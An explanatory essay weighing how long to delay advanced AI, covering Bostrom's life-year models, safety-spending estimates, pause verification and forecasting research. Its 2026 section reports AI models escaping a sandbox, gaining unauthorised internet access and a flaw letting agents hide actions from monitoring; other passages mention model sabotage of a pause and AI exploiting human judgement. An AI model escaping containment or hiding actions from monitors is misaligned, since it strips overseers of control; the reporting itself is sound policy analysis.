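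The result could change if about 70 years of life were enough for anyone. Old people would have little left to gain, while the young could lose most of a normal life, so a fair policy would delay AI for longer. Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month out of a year of remaining life for excellent health. Their answers suggest that many very old people still value more life, even in poor health.

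People also care about their families. A grandmother might accept a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who might want an earlier one so that she can benefit. Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out.

He also says that a delay might never end, even if it makes sense to each group of decision-makers. If those in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades, then by the time the launch is due, a new group with its own reasons to wait may have replaced them. He expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but thinks it could happen if one international body controlled the launch date.

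### Why the impersonal view waits longer

In the earlier illustration, AI starts with a 50% risk that falls by 5% of its remaining level each year, and background risk is 0.2% a year. Under those assumptions, the best wait is about 51 years according to Binder's timing rule from *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. For someone alive today, however, the danger of waiting is their own death, at about 2.5% a year. Using that figure instead of 0.2% reduces the best wait to about 8 years.

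| Length of wait | Chance that a person now alive reaches a successful launch | Chance that civilisation reaches a successful launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 8 years | 55% | 66% |
| 30 years | 42% | 84% |
| 51 years | 26% | 87% |

After 8 years, the risk from launching AI is still about 33%. Waiting until year 51 would reduce it to about 4%, but by then new generations would have replaced most of the people alive at the start. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and a risk several times larger can be rational if only people alive today count.

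### What the living would pay for safety

People alive today could also reduce the risk from AI by spending money on safety instead of delaying development. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) assumes that AI will be built and calculates how much a society should spend on making it safer. American government agencies value an average life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US economic output per head (about $85,000).

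Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic. Faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, Americans limited economic activity and gave up nearly 4% of a year's output. He doesn't claim this was the right amount to give up, but many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. In one survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of that risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

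Whether spending is justified depends on how much it reduces the risk, as well as on how much people are willing to pay. In his main case, AI carries a one-off 1% risk of killing everyone in ten years' time. Spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount of spending could remove more than half. People discount the future at about 1% a year and place no value on later generations. Under these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of its output on safety every year for ten years, or about $13,000 per American a year. This would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

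The recommended amount depends heavily on the assumptions. It falls to 8.3% of output if the starting risk is 0.5%, or to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk can be removed. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about a future generation as large as the present population.

Jones also tried ten million combinations of assumptions, with the starting risk anywhere between zero and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the combinations. But in a third of them it was zero, usually because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it.

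In the main case, removing all the removable risk is worth about 0.6 of a year's output to each person. Suppose spending a year's output would remove half of that risk, and people can spend for ten years. A rough test of whether to spend is to multiply these numbers, and any result above 1 justifies some spending. Here the result is 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3. If the starting risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the result would be 0.3, and people should spend nothing. The case for spending also depends on how well safety work turns money into lower risk, which is far less certain than the value of a life.

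In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones considered how much risk people should accept from an AI that would raise economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. As Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run such an AI, given a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. Jones was surprised to find that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also lowers death rates.

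By rough arithmetic using the value of life in Jones's 2025 paper, living longer matters much more than getting richer. Jones values the remaining 40 years of an average American's life at about 180 times annual consumption, or 4.5 times annual consumption for each year. Under his formula for how income affects well-being, even unlimited wealth would make a year of life only about 22% better, so wealth alone would not justify a risk of death above 18%. Ignoring discounting, a risk of up to 50% could be worth taking if AI doubled people's remaining years without making them richer.

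Someone who values their own life highly can have good reason to spend heavily on safety and also to accept considerable risk for the chance of a much longer life. Spending on safety also has an advantage over delay because it doesn't itself require a wait during which people die. In Bostrom's basic model with a 50% starting risk, raising the yearly safety gain from 5% to 10% reduces the risk at the best launch date from 32% to 19%, while lengthening the wait by only about seven months.

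### Objections to counting only life-years

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's model mostly ignores what people want. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. An advocate of the model could reply that these people are confused about their own interests, but Häggström considers acting on that reply unacceptably paternalistic when the risk might be as high as 95%. In Bostrom's basic model, launching immediately at a 95% risk is best only if waiting would make AI almost no safer.

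Häggström also thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without informed consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he suggests requiring a solid majority of the world's population. This is a reasonable objection to a small group deciding alone. A majority vote would not settle the conflict between young and old, though, because a healthy majority could vote for a delay that most of the sick would not survive.

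Bostrom's treatment of risk as an average raises a separate problem. He notes that the probability of catastrophe in his model could also stand for the share of people expected to die from the launch. One commenter pointed out that, in the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for centuries. Most people would find the second option monstrous, yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild.

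Bostrom replied that his simplest model leaves out how benefits and harms are distributed, and that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing a technology to go ahead, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. People who care about equality might also object that the lottery treats its winners and losers so unequally. These replies give reasons to reject the lottery, but they don't make the gamble with everyone's lives more attractive.

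The benefits of success could be unequal too. Suppose only one person in ten received the new medicine. Life expectancy after a successful launch would still average 176 years, and launching now would still be better than never launching as long as the risk was below 77%. But nine people in ten would face that risk without gaining any extra years.

Other commenters thought Bostrom too optimistic about superintelligence and too pessimistic about everything else. Ordinary medical research might extend life without superintelligence, and some people might preserve their brains in the hope that later technology could revive them. Under the model's formula, with a 50% starting risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to about 15 if ordinary medicine doubles people's remaining years from 40 to 80. If medicine stays as it is today but superintelligence extends those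 40 years only to 60, the best wait is about 19 years.

Bostrom thinks it might make sense to launch advanced AI in about 50 years if people expected the rate of ageing-related decline to fall by 90% within five years, since most people now living could still expect to be alive then. Critics complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. He agreed that better longevity medicine would justify a longer delay, but replied that progress has been slow. He also thought brain preservation might already work, but that very few people choose it.

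A failed launch could also be worse than death, for example if a few people used AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If every failure were as bad as 1,400 years of good life would be good, the 97% threshold would fall to about 49%. That assumption is extreme, but even a modest chance of such outcomes is a reason for more caution. However, Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which could raise the tolerable chance of misalignment.

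The deepest disagreement is over leaving out future people. Häggström says he cares about later generations, a concern the calculation leaves out. Bostrom states the omission clearly, but Häggström still holds him responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first, when policymakers might act on it.

In reply to similar complaints, Bostrom said that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, and that examining one part of a complicated moral question at a time can be useful. His earlier papers examined the impersonal view in the same way. The paper also says that its results do not support any particular policy. This is a good defence of the method, but a reader who remembers only the 97% could easily mistake one side of the argument for a recommendation.

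### Whether voters would accept a long delay

In the online exchange about delay, one participant expected people to vote against a 1,000-year wait because they care too little about distant descendants. Commenters on Bostrom's paper disagreed about whether people in general care that little. Some thought they do, and cited falling birth rates and greenhouse gas emissions that keep rising after decades of argument. Others replied that governments make climate plans decades ahead and require nuclear waste to stay sealed for hundreds of years.

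Bostrom answered that governments follow no consistent moral theory, but come closer to serving their present citizens than to treating all possible future people equally. They spend much less on the distant future than on current services, and often leave later generations large debts. This suggests that most people care somewhat about the future, but much less than the impersonal view requires. It does not show that they would vote against delay.

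Even a selfish voter can have good reason to want a delay. In the illustration with a 50% starting risk that falls by 5% a year, any wait of up to about 19 years gives a person now alive a better chance of reaching a successful launch than launching at once. For a selfish voter, a 1,000-year delay is the same as never launching, but one who discounts their own future at 3% a year should still prefer it to an immediate launch if the risk is above 44%, assuming a successful launch would make life longer but no better. That voter would much prefer a delay of about a decade.

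Public support for slowing AI is hard to interpret. People may want a slower pace because they fear for their lives or their jobs, or because they dislike the idea of radically longer lives. People with any of these motives might still be unwilling to give something up for those born centuries from now. An opinion poll could test their willingness only if it stated how long the delay would last and what they might lose by it. Motives also affect how long a delay would hold, since voters who support it out of fear may change their minds once AI seems safe enough for them.

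### Weighing the two views

Someone who is unsure whether future people should count as much as the living could act on the view they find more convincing. This approach is easy to apply but gives no weight to the other view, even if they think it has a 45% chance of being right.

Another method is to multiply each view's stakes by the probability that the view is correct. If both views measure stakes in lives, the impersonal view nearly always has the larger weighted stakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the future could contain ten trillion people and that the impersonal view has a 1% chance of being right. Its weighted stakes are 100 billion lives, more than ten times the number of people now alive. Even a tiny probability that the impersonal view is right would then decide the question, much as tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes do in Pascal's mugging. Lives are also not an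 obvious common measure, because the two views disagree about which lives count.

A more balanced method scores both views on the same scale, from 0% to 100%. In the 50% illustration, the person-affecting score could be the chance that someone now alive reaches a good launch, and the impersonal score could be the chance that civilisation does. If the two scores have equal weight, the best wait is about 20 years. It falls to about 12 years if the person-affecting score has 80% of the weight, and rises to about 37 years if the impersonal score does.

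Supporters of the two views could also bargain, as parties do in a parliament. Bostrom has suggested that the person-affecting view might have a place in such an arrangement. Its supporters might accept a longer delay in return for heavy spending on ordinary medicine, which would help more people alive today survive until advanced AI arrives. Both sides could support spending on safety research, since faster progress would make the launch better by either view's standards.

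A small sacrifice by people alive today could also greatly reduce the risk to later generations. One commenter proposed testing what would happen if people were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. In Bostrom's basic model, with a 50% starting risk that falls by a tenth each year, this would move the launch from about 9 years away to nearly 20 and reduce the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

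Someone in doubt doesn't need to choose the weights very precisely either. In the illustration with equal weights, any wait between 15 and 30 years scores within about one percentage point of the best. A 200-year wait is too long for civilisation in this illustration, and almost nobody alive today would live to benefit. Supporters of a 200-year delay would have to show that background risk is well below 0.2% a year, or that making AI safe takes much longer than the illustration assumes.

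## How much safety extra time buys, and whether a long delay can hold

The earlier illustrations assumed that each year of waiting removes a fixed share of the remaining risk from AI, such as 5%. Nobody has measured that rate. Even people who want AI development to slow down disagree about whether the tenth year of waiting would do more good than the first.

In an online debate with MacAskill, Dai argued that without a long pause, perhaps of several decades, people would probably fail to deal with at least one of AI's dangers other than a takeover. MacAskill also favours slowing down, but he objected to making an acceptable level of risk the goal. He wanted to compare how much good each extra stretch of time would do.

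### Why the first months may matter most

MacAskill considers the value of lengthening the period in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software. He thinks this value rises no faster than the logarithm of the period's length. On a logarithmic curve, every doubling is worth the same, so going from six months to a year gains as much as going from one decade to two. He expects the extra six months to gain more than the extra decade, because research problems usually show diminishing returns and there is nothing more to gain once a problem is completely solved. The six months would also be far easier to get.

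One reason to expect a curve of this shape is that we don't know how hard the problems are. Suppose the work is as likely to take six months to a year as ten to twenty years, and the same goes for every other doubling. Then each doubling of the available time adds the same amount to the chance of finishing.

But a logarithmic curve does not rule out a long delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a six-month delay gives a survival probability of 50% and each doubling of the delay adds five percentage points. If the only drawback of waiting is a background risk of 0.1% a year, the best delay under Binder's rule is about 83 years. If the drawback is instead the 2.5% yearly death rate that Bostrom uses for people now alive, the best delay is a little over four years. On the impersonal view, MacAskill's preference for short delays therefore depends heavily on long ones being hard to get.

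He also sees ways to make progress without delaying AI. Developers could prepare training methods and tools so that AI starts work on these problems months earlier. Governments could agree that AI systems must obey the law, and auditors could search models for hidden loyalties that might help someone stage a coup. Dai worries that using AI to work on these problems could backfire. On philosophical questions, people can check an AI's progress only with their own judgement, and it may be easier for an AI to exploit that judgement than to make real progress. If Dai is wrong, a few months of work by fast AI philosophers might replace decades of human thought. He notes that AI could speed up philosophy and strategy more than science, because they don't require waiting for experiments.

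### Several problems at once

Dai gave three reasons to expect increasing returns. One is that humanity may have to solve several problems, and failing at any of them could lose most of the future's value. His example uses the formula

f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

where x is the number of years of waiting and f(x) is the chance of solving one problem. The chance of failure starts at 50% and halves every ten years. If there are four such problems, the chance of solving them all is f(x) multiplied by itself four times, or f(x)^4.

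| Years of waiting | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6% |
| 10 | 75% | 32% |
| 20 | 87.5% | 59% |
| 30 | 94% | 77% |

With one problem, the first decade adds 0.25 to the chance of success and the second adds 0.125. With four problems, the second decade adds slightly more than the first, about 0.27 compared with about 0.25, because early progress on one problem does little good while the other three are still likely to go wrong.

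The third decade adds less, only about 0.19, because returns start to diminish once each of the four problems has a 75% chance of being solved. If each had started at 90%, returns would have diminished from the beginning. With more problems, returns start to diminish later, after 20 years for eight problems and after 30 for sixteen.

Multiplying the chances also assumes that success on each problem is independent of success on the others. If the same insight would solve all four, they behave like a single problem, and the increasing returns disappear. The increasing returns would also disappear if each problem affected a separate quarter of the future's value, since solving one would then be worthwhile whatever happened to the rest.

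How quickly the problems can be solved matters even more than how many there are. In Dai's formula, with four problems, going from ten years to twenty raises the chance of success by about 28 times as much as going from six months to a year. With only one problem, it raises it by more than seven times as much. If the chance of failure halved every three months instead of every ten years, going from six months to a year would add about 0.29 to the chance of solving all four, and the second decade would add almost nothing. Learning to contain a particular AI system might be quick, but Dai expects working out what philosophical reasoning is to take decades.

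### Enhanced humans and a wiser society

Dai also expects returns to increase because people might become more intelligent during a long pause, and each new generation of enhanced researchers could speed up the work. Yudkowsky and Soares see this enhancement as the main purpose of a pause because they think even today's geniuses could not make superintelligence safe.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity, estimates that biological enhancement would take more than a decade. Scientists would have to develop the techniques and use them to create enhanced people, who would then do safety research at the speed of biological brains. If the enhancement had to begin before birth, the first researchers would be unlikely to be ready within 20 years. Enhancement would then add nothing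 to a ten-year pause but might add a great deal to a 40-year one.

Brain emulation, or reproducing a human brain's workings on a computer, could be more powerful, because emulated researchers could think quickly and work in large numbers. Carlsmith thinks it is far off. But he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly, so a much larger effort might speed it up. AI could also help, though researchers would still have to wait for slow biological experiments. Enhanced or emulated people might also seek power, just as a badly trained AI might. Carlsmith thinks it more promising to use the time to build AI systems that can do safety research.

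Dai's remaining reason is that society might cross a threshold of competence, for example by becoming wise enough to see that it should keep AI on hold until the risk is acceptable, and to act on that. The last bit of progress towards the threshold would be worth far more than all the progress before it. But nobody knows where the threshold is. If it could be five years away or 500, the expected benefit is spread over all the years in between, and the curve looks more like MacAskill's. Society would also have to keep the pause going until it reached the threshold.

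### A short pause near the end

Bostrom favours a short pause once the real system exists because he expects safety progress to be uneven. Before then, researchers must make do with theory and weaker systems, so progress is moderate. Afterwards they can also use the system itself to help with the work. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall", and divides the time from that point into four phases:

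- Phase 2a lasts for weeks or months, with very rapid progress.
- Phase 2b lasts about a year. Progress is still fast, although researchers have already made the easiest improvements.
- Phase 2c lasts several years, with progress back at about its earlier pace.
- Phase 2d has no end. Progress is very slow and depends on basic research or new kinds of AI.

Across a wide range of assumptions, the best policy in this model is to pause for months or a few years once the system exists. It is often also best to build the system sooner, because safety improves faster when people can work on the real system. Bostrom sums up this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case, where advanced AI would normally be five years away, the best policy is to launch it after 1.3 years.

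These results count only people now alive, but early safety gains would also shorten the best delay on the impersonal view. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 40% when the system first exists. It halves in three months and halves again over the following year, to 10%. For the next five years it falls by 5% of its remaining level each year, and after that by only 1% a year. With a death rate of 2.5% a year, people now alive do best if the pause ends after 15 months. On the impersonal view, with a background risk of 0.1% a year and no other downside to waiting, the best pause lasts just over six years.

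It may be better to adjust the delay in response to test results than to fix its length in advance. In another version of the model, developers run a test each time safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk. The chance that the system fails the test equals its risk of causing a catastrophe, so a system with a 90% risk will fail nine times out of ten, while one with a 20% risk will pass four times out of five. Such tests are good at catching very dangerous systems but poor at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best policy is to launch sooner after passes and wait longer after failures, which helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

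The phases are assumptions that suit some problems better than others. Having the finished system might help researchers find out whether it hides its intentions, but it would help them less to decide what a good future looks like, unless people could trust the AI's answers. Bostrom also cites the danger from AI already in use as a reason to keep a late pause short.

Choosing the right moment would also be hard. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, describes the same idea in *Pause For Thought* as a "surgical pause", in which the leading developers stop just before AI becomes dangerous and use their lead to work on safety. If China were two years behind, the pause could last just under two years. But developers might not recognise the moment or know how large their lead was.

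### Who runs the pause

In another online discussion, one commenter argued that good management would matter more than the length of a pause. They would rather have a one-year pause run by a safety researcher they trusted than a three-year pause run by the average leader of an AI company. AI systems would do most of the research during a late pause, so the speed of that research would depend on which systems the managers dared to use.

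The commenter illustrated this with three imaginary models. The weakest speeds up research 10 times and carries a 0.2% risk of catastrophe a year. The next speeds it up 20 times with a 1% risk a year, and the strongest 40 times with a 5% risk a year. Suppose making AI safe would take human researchers 40 years. The table adds either a background risk of 0.1% a year or, for a person now alive, a 2.5% yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes.

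| Model in use | Time needed | Chance that civilisation fails to survive the pause | Chance that a person now alive dies during the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 4 years | 1.2% | 10.4% |
| Middle | 2 years | 2.2% | 6.8% |
| Strongest | 1 year | 5.1% | 7.4% |

The slowest and safest model is best for civilisation, but the middle one is best for someone alive today. Managers would have to choose without knowing the true risks. They would also have to watch for sabotage by the models and stop anyone from stealing them, since a thief with a powerful model could force the pause to end early.

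The commenter guessed that good management could make safety research more than ten times faster, and that making a pause ten times longer would take an immense amount of diplomacy. Another participant disagreed with the premise because they thought AI might become dangerous before it was much help with research. Developers would then have to stop earlier, and people would have to do more of the work. And if a pause of fixed length would end in disaster however people used it, a three-year pause would be worth three times as much as a one-year pause.

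### The chance that a delay holds

The expected value of a delay is its benefit multiplied by the chance that governments or companies adopt it and the chance that it then lasts, minus the expected harm from a failed attempt. A pause that would raise the probability of survival by ten percentage points if it held, but lower it by four if it collapsed, is worth starting only if its chance of holding is above about 29%.

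Small yearly risks of breakdown add up quickly.

| Chance of breakdown each year | Lasts 2 years | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 95% | 78% | 37% |
| 2% | 96% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 5% | 90% | 60% | 8% | almost never |

A delay needs a yearly risk of breakdown of no more than about 0.35% to have an even chance of lasting 200 years. The risk could fall over time, since a rule that has lasted 50 years may have become part of ordinary life, but nobody can count on that when the rule is new.

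The risk that a pause breaks down can turn increasing returns from a longer pause into diminishing ones. If a pause has a 5% chance of ending each year, the first decade adds about 19 percentage points to the chance of success in Dai's four-problem example, and the second adds only about 13. This assumes that developers launch AI as soon as the pause breaks down, and that the breakdown does no further harm.

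It can still make sense to campaign for a long delay that will probably not happen. Suppose one campaign has a 20% chance of extending a pause from six months to a year, and another has a 1% chance of extending one from ten years to twenty. On MacAskill's curve, the first campaign has at least 20 times the expected value of the second. In Dai's example with four slow problems, the second is slightly better, because the extra decade would gain 28 times as much as the extra six months. These probabilities are invented, and the second campaign could begin only if a ten-year pause were already in place.

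### Why rivals might agree

In the simplest pause, which needs no agreement, a company with a lead stops to work on safety until a competitor catches up. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends by itself, but he thinks any lead today is only a few months. A government can make all the companies in its country wait longer, until foreign competitors catch up. A delay of decades needs the agreement of rival governments, or the power to force them.

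Carlsmith thinks rivals deciding whether to race may be in something like a "stag hunt", a game in which hunters do best by catching a stag together, but each will go after a hare if they expect the others to give up. Rivals in that position could agree to go slowly, whereas people often assume they never could because each would gain by racing whatever the other did. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your own country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. Your country should therefore race if the rival does, but if the rival waits, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk.

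Waiting could then be in a country's interest even if it strongly dislikes its rival. Suppose a joint slowdown leads to a world halfway in value between one led by that country and one led by the rival. Waiting is better for the country if it values a world led by the rival at more than about a ninth of a world it leads itself. The argument fails if either government doesn't believe in the danger, since that government will race whatever the other does. It also requires each side to be confident that the other is waiting.

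### Checking for cheating

Inspectors can check computing power more easily than research, because few companies make the most advanced chips and the largest data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Research on algorithms needs much less equipment, and a government could sponsor it in secret.

Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. One with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. The estimated halving time ranges from 5 to 14 months, so the smaller project could take anywhere from about three to eight years.

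A pause would probably slow this progress, because researchers need a lot of computing power for their experiments, though AI that can do research might speed it up again. The project with a hundredth of the computing power would take 50 years to catch up only if the halving time rose from eight months to about seven and a half years. Governments could also tighten the limits on computing as algorithms improved. Carlsmith concludes that a large group of countries could probably be confident of a pause for at least a few years, but he sees secret research as a serious and possibly fatal obstacle to one that lasts for decades. The Soviet Union, for example, ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years despite the treaty banning such weapons, which had no effective system of inspection.

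An international pause would also be difficult to end safely. Within one country, a regulator can examine a company's secrets and decide whether its next model is safe, much as aviation authorities approve aircraft without building any. An international body would employ people from rival countries, so the United States might expect anything it disclosed to reach China and help secret projects there. Governments could avoid this by sharing the research openly, but then the leading country would lose its advantage. They could also refuse to approve any new systems, but that would make it hard to use the pause for testing or ever to end it.

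*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty that would halt development until superintelligence could be built safely. It concedes that a halt would give up the American lead, risk leaking sensitive information through inspections, and hurt industry and financial markets, but argues that a race would be more dangerous.

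Stockpiled hardware makes a complete stop less stable. If algorithms kept improving at the present rate for ten years, the computing power needed for a given result would fall about 33,000-fold. Anyone with a large store of chips who then broke the agreement could make an enormous jump in AI ability, even without better chips. Letting AI advance slowly under supervision would leave less room for such a jump. Carlsmith recommends something similar, with checks at every new level of ability instead of a single pause that ends when someone declares the problem solved.

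### A plan for one decade

The most detailed proposal for a slowdown of this kind is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, published in July 2026 by Kokotajlo and five co-authors. They present it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In their scenario, superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Companies in several countries keep building better AI, slowly and under inspection. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look*, that to let outsiders check their work, companies should disclose everything except their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

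The decade would go towards making AI safe, spreading power over it more widely and keeping the process reversible. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy in this scenario grows very rapidly, and only 8% of Americans still do paid work by the mid-2030s. People now alive would therefore lose less than under a complete stop, though many would still die before superintelligence could help them.

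Plan A tries to deter cheating as well as detect it. Each country would keep its newest computers where the other could reach them, so a government that broke the agreement would risk losing the machines it needed to get ahead. Plan A also explains why a Chinese project hidden beneath a hydroelectric dam would probably fail. One critic praises the design but points out that people would still have to interpret what the inspectors found. An unexplained gap in a country's chip records might be a clerical error or the first sign of a secret programme, and officials might prefer whichever explanation preserved the agreement.

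Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks the bigger obstacle is bargaining. Plan A would give China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and a place near the technological frontier. These terms give China good reasons to sign, but they are also the ones Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see an agreement that protected a decisive American lead as containment. Better inspection cannot settle this, because the two governments could trust the inspectors completely and still disagree about who should end up ahead.

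### What happened in 2026

The delays that companies tried in 2026 were far shorter. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

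The September pause is some evidence that a late pause can bring quick gains. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI repaired before it resumed training. But three weeks later, two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, disclosed further weaknesses that they had found in a review earlier in the year (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the repairs. All this work was about containing AI, and it provides little evidence about how quickly people could learn to give AI good goals.

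Other delays proposed during the year are also much shorter than those in the philosophical argument. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested gaining an extra year or two, and the letter "Pacing the Frontier" is about pace. If MacAskill's curve held even for very short pauses, going from 11 days to a year would be worth as much as going from one year to 33. On that view, an extra year or two would be a large improvement on what companies have done so far, but if the problems are as slow to solve as Dai thinks, that extra time would achieve very little.

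Governments have so far agreed to talk about AI without agreeing to slow it down. Before the American and Chinese presidents met in September, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised readers not to expect a slowdown from them, but not to rule one out. The presidents agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they would keep competing, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

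Later that month the presidents met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI, though neither government put this in writing. VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence and anything that would "stifle" it. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A channel for reporting incidents could build some of the trust a slowdown would need, but these agreements don't limit how fast either country can build AI.

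Supporters of a slowdown may also have less time to arrange one than they had hoped. In November, four months after Plan A, the AI Futures Project published a forecast titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". That month it also proposed verified disclosure of how companies use their computing power, which it called a promising first step towards pacing the frontier. Such disclosure would be much easier to introduce than a ten-year treaty, which would need something like it anyway.

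Political will could still change quickly if AI caused a disaster or began to transform everyday life. Carlsmith repeats Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. The war shows how much countries can do when they believe their survival is at stake. But it lasted only six years, so it is weaker evidence that they could sustain such an effort for several generations.

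## What institutional wisdom is and whether it can be improved

The case for a 200-year delay assumes that governments would use the time to become wiser. Whether they could do so depends on which qualities make an institution wise and how far anyone has managed to improve them.

### The parts of institutional wisdom

A wise institution forms accurate beliefs, chooses good aims and acts on both. Good aims include concern for future people, who cannot vote or object to decisions made today. Acting well includes noticing and correcting mistakes.

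A failure in any of these can undo success in the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government has an 80% chance of recognising that an AI system is dangerous, a 70% chance of then wanting to hold it back, and a 30% chance of succeeding if it tries. Its overall chance of holding the system back is about 17%. If it were certain to recognise the danger, this would rise to only 21%, while doubling its chance of succeeding would raise it to 34%. So it matters a great deal which ability is weakest.

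An institution can be intelligent without being wise. For example, a government might predict protests weeks ahead and use its forecasts to arrest the organisers, so more accurate forecasts would make it more harmful. If it could also use advanced AI to keep itself in power forever, better forecasting could make the long-term future worse.

Good intentions are not enough either. In *Evaluation of Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points to the overpopulation scare of the twentieth century, which inspired mass sterilisation and population control in India and China. The people who feared famine were thinking about the future, and the governments had the power to act. But the predicted shortages did not arrive, and the programmes terribly harmed the people subjected to them.

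Even accurate warnings and sensible plans can fail in practice. The *Longtermist institutional reform report* from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, notes that before Covid-19 Britain had a reputation as one of the countries best prepared for a pandemic, but that it handled Covid-19 less well than people had hoped.

### What the forecasting tournaments found

The best evidence that institutions can improve concerns the accuracy of their beliefs. In 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a tournament in which five university teams competed to forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won.

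*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments from the tournament's first two years. The team started with 2,246 volunteers and randomly assigned them to different conditions. Some received about 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them to consider how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. Some worked alone, while others worked in teams, sharing information and criticising one another's reasoning. The volunteers estimated the probability of events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012, and could update their estimates until the question closed.

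The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecaster's probabilities and what happened. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2, which is the worst. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. The table shows average scores from the second year for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

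| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, with training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

A score of 0.39 on a yes-or-no question is equivalent to giving the correct outcome a 56% chance, and a score of 0.19 is equivalent to giving it a 69% chance. Training improved accuracy a little, and teamwork improved it more. Both effects remained after the researchers controlled for how early people made their forecasts and how often they updated them.

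The researchers placed the superforecasters, 60 people from the top 2% of first-year forecasters, in five elite teams. Their scores did not slip back towards the average in the second year, as would be expected if their early success had been luck. But the researchers had chosen them for their ability, so their lead does not show how much elite teams would help ordinary officials.

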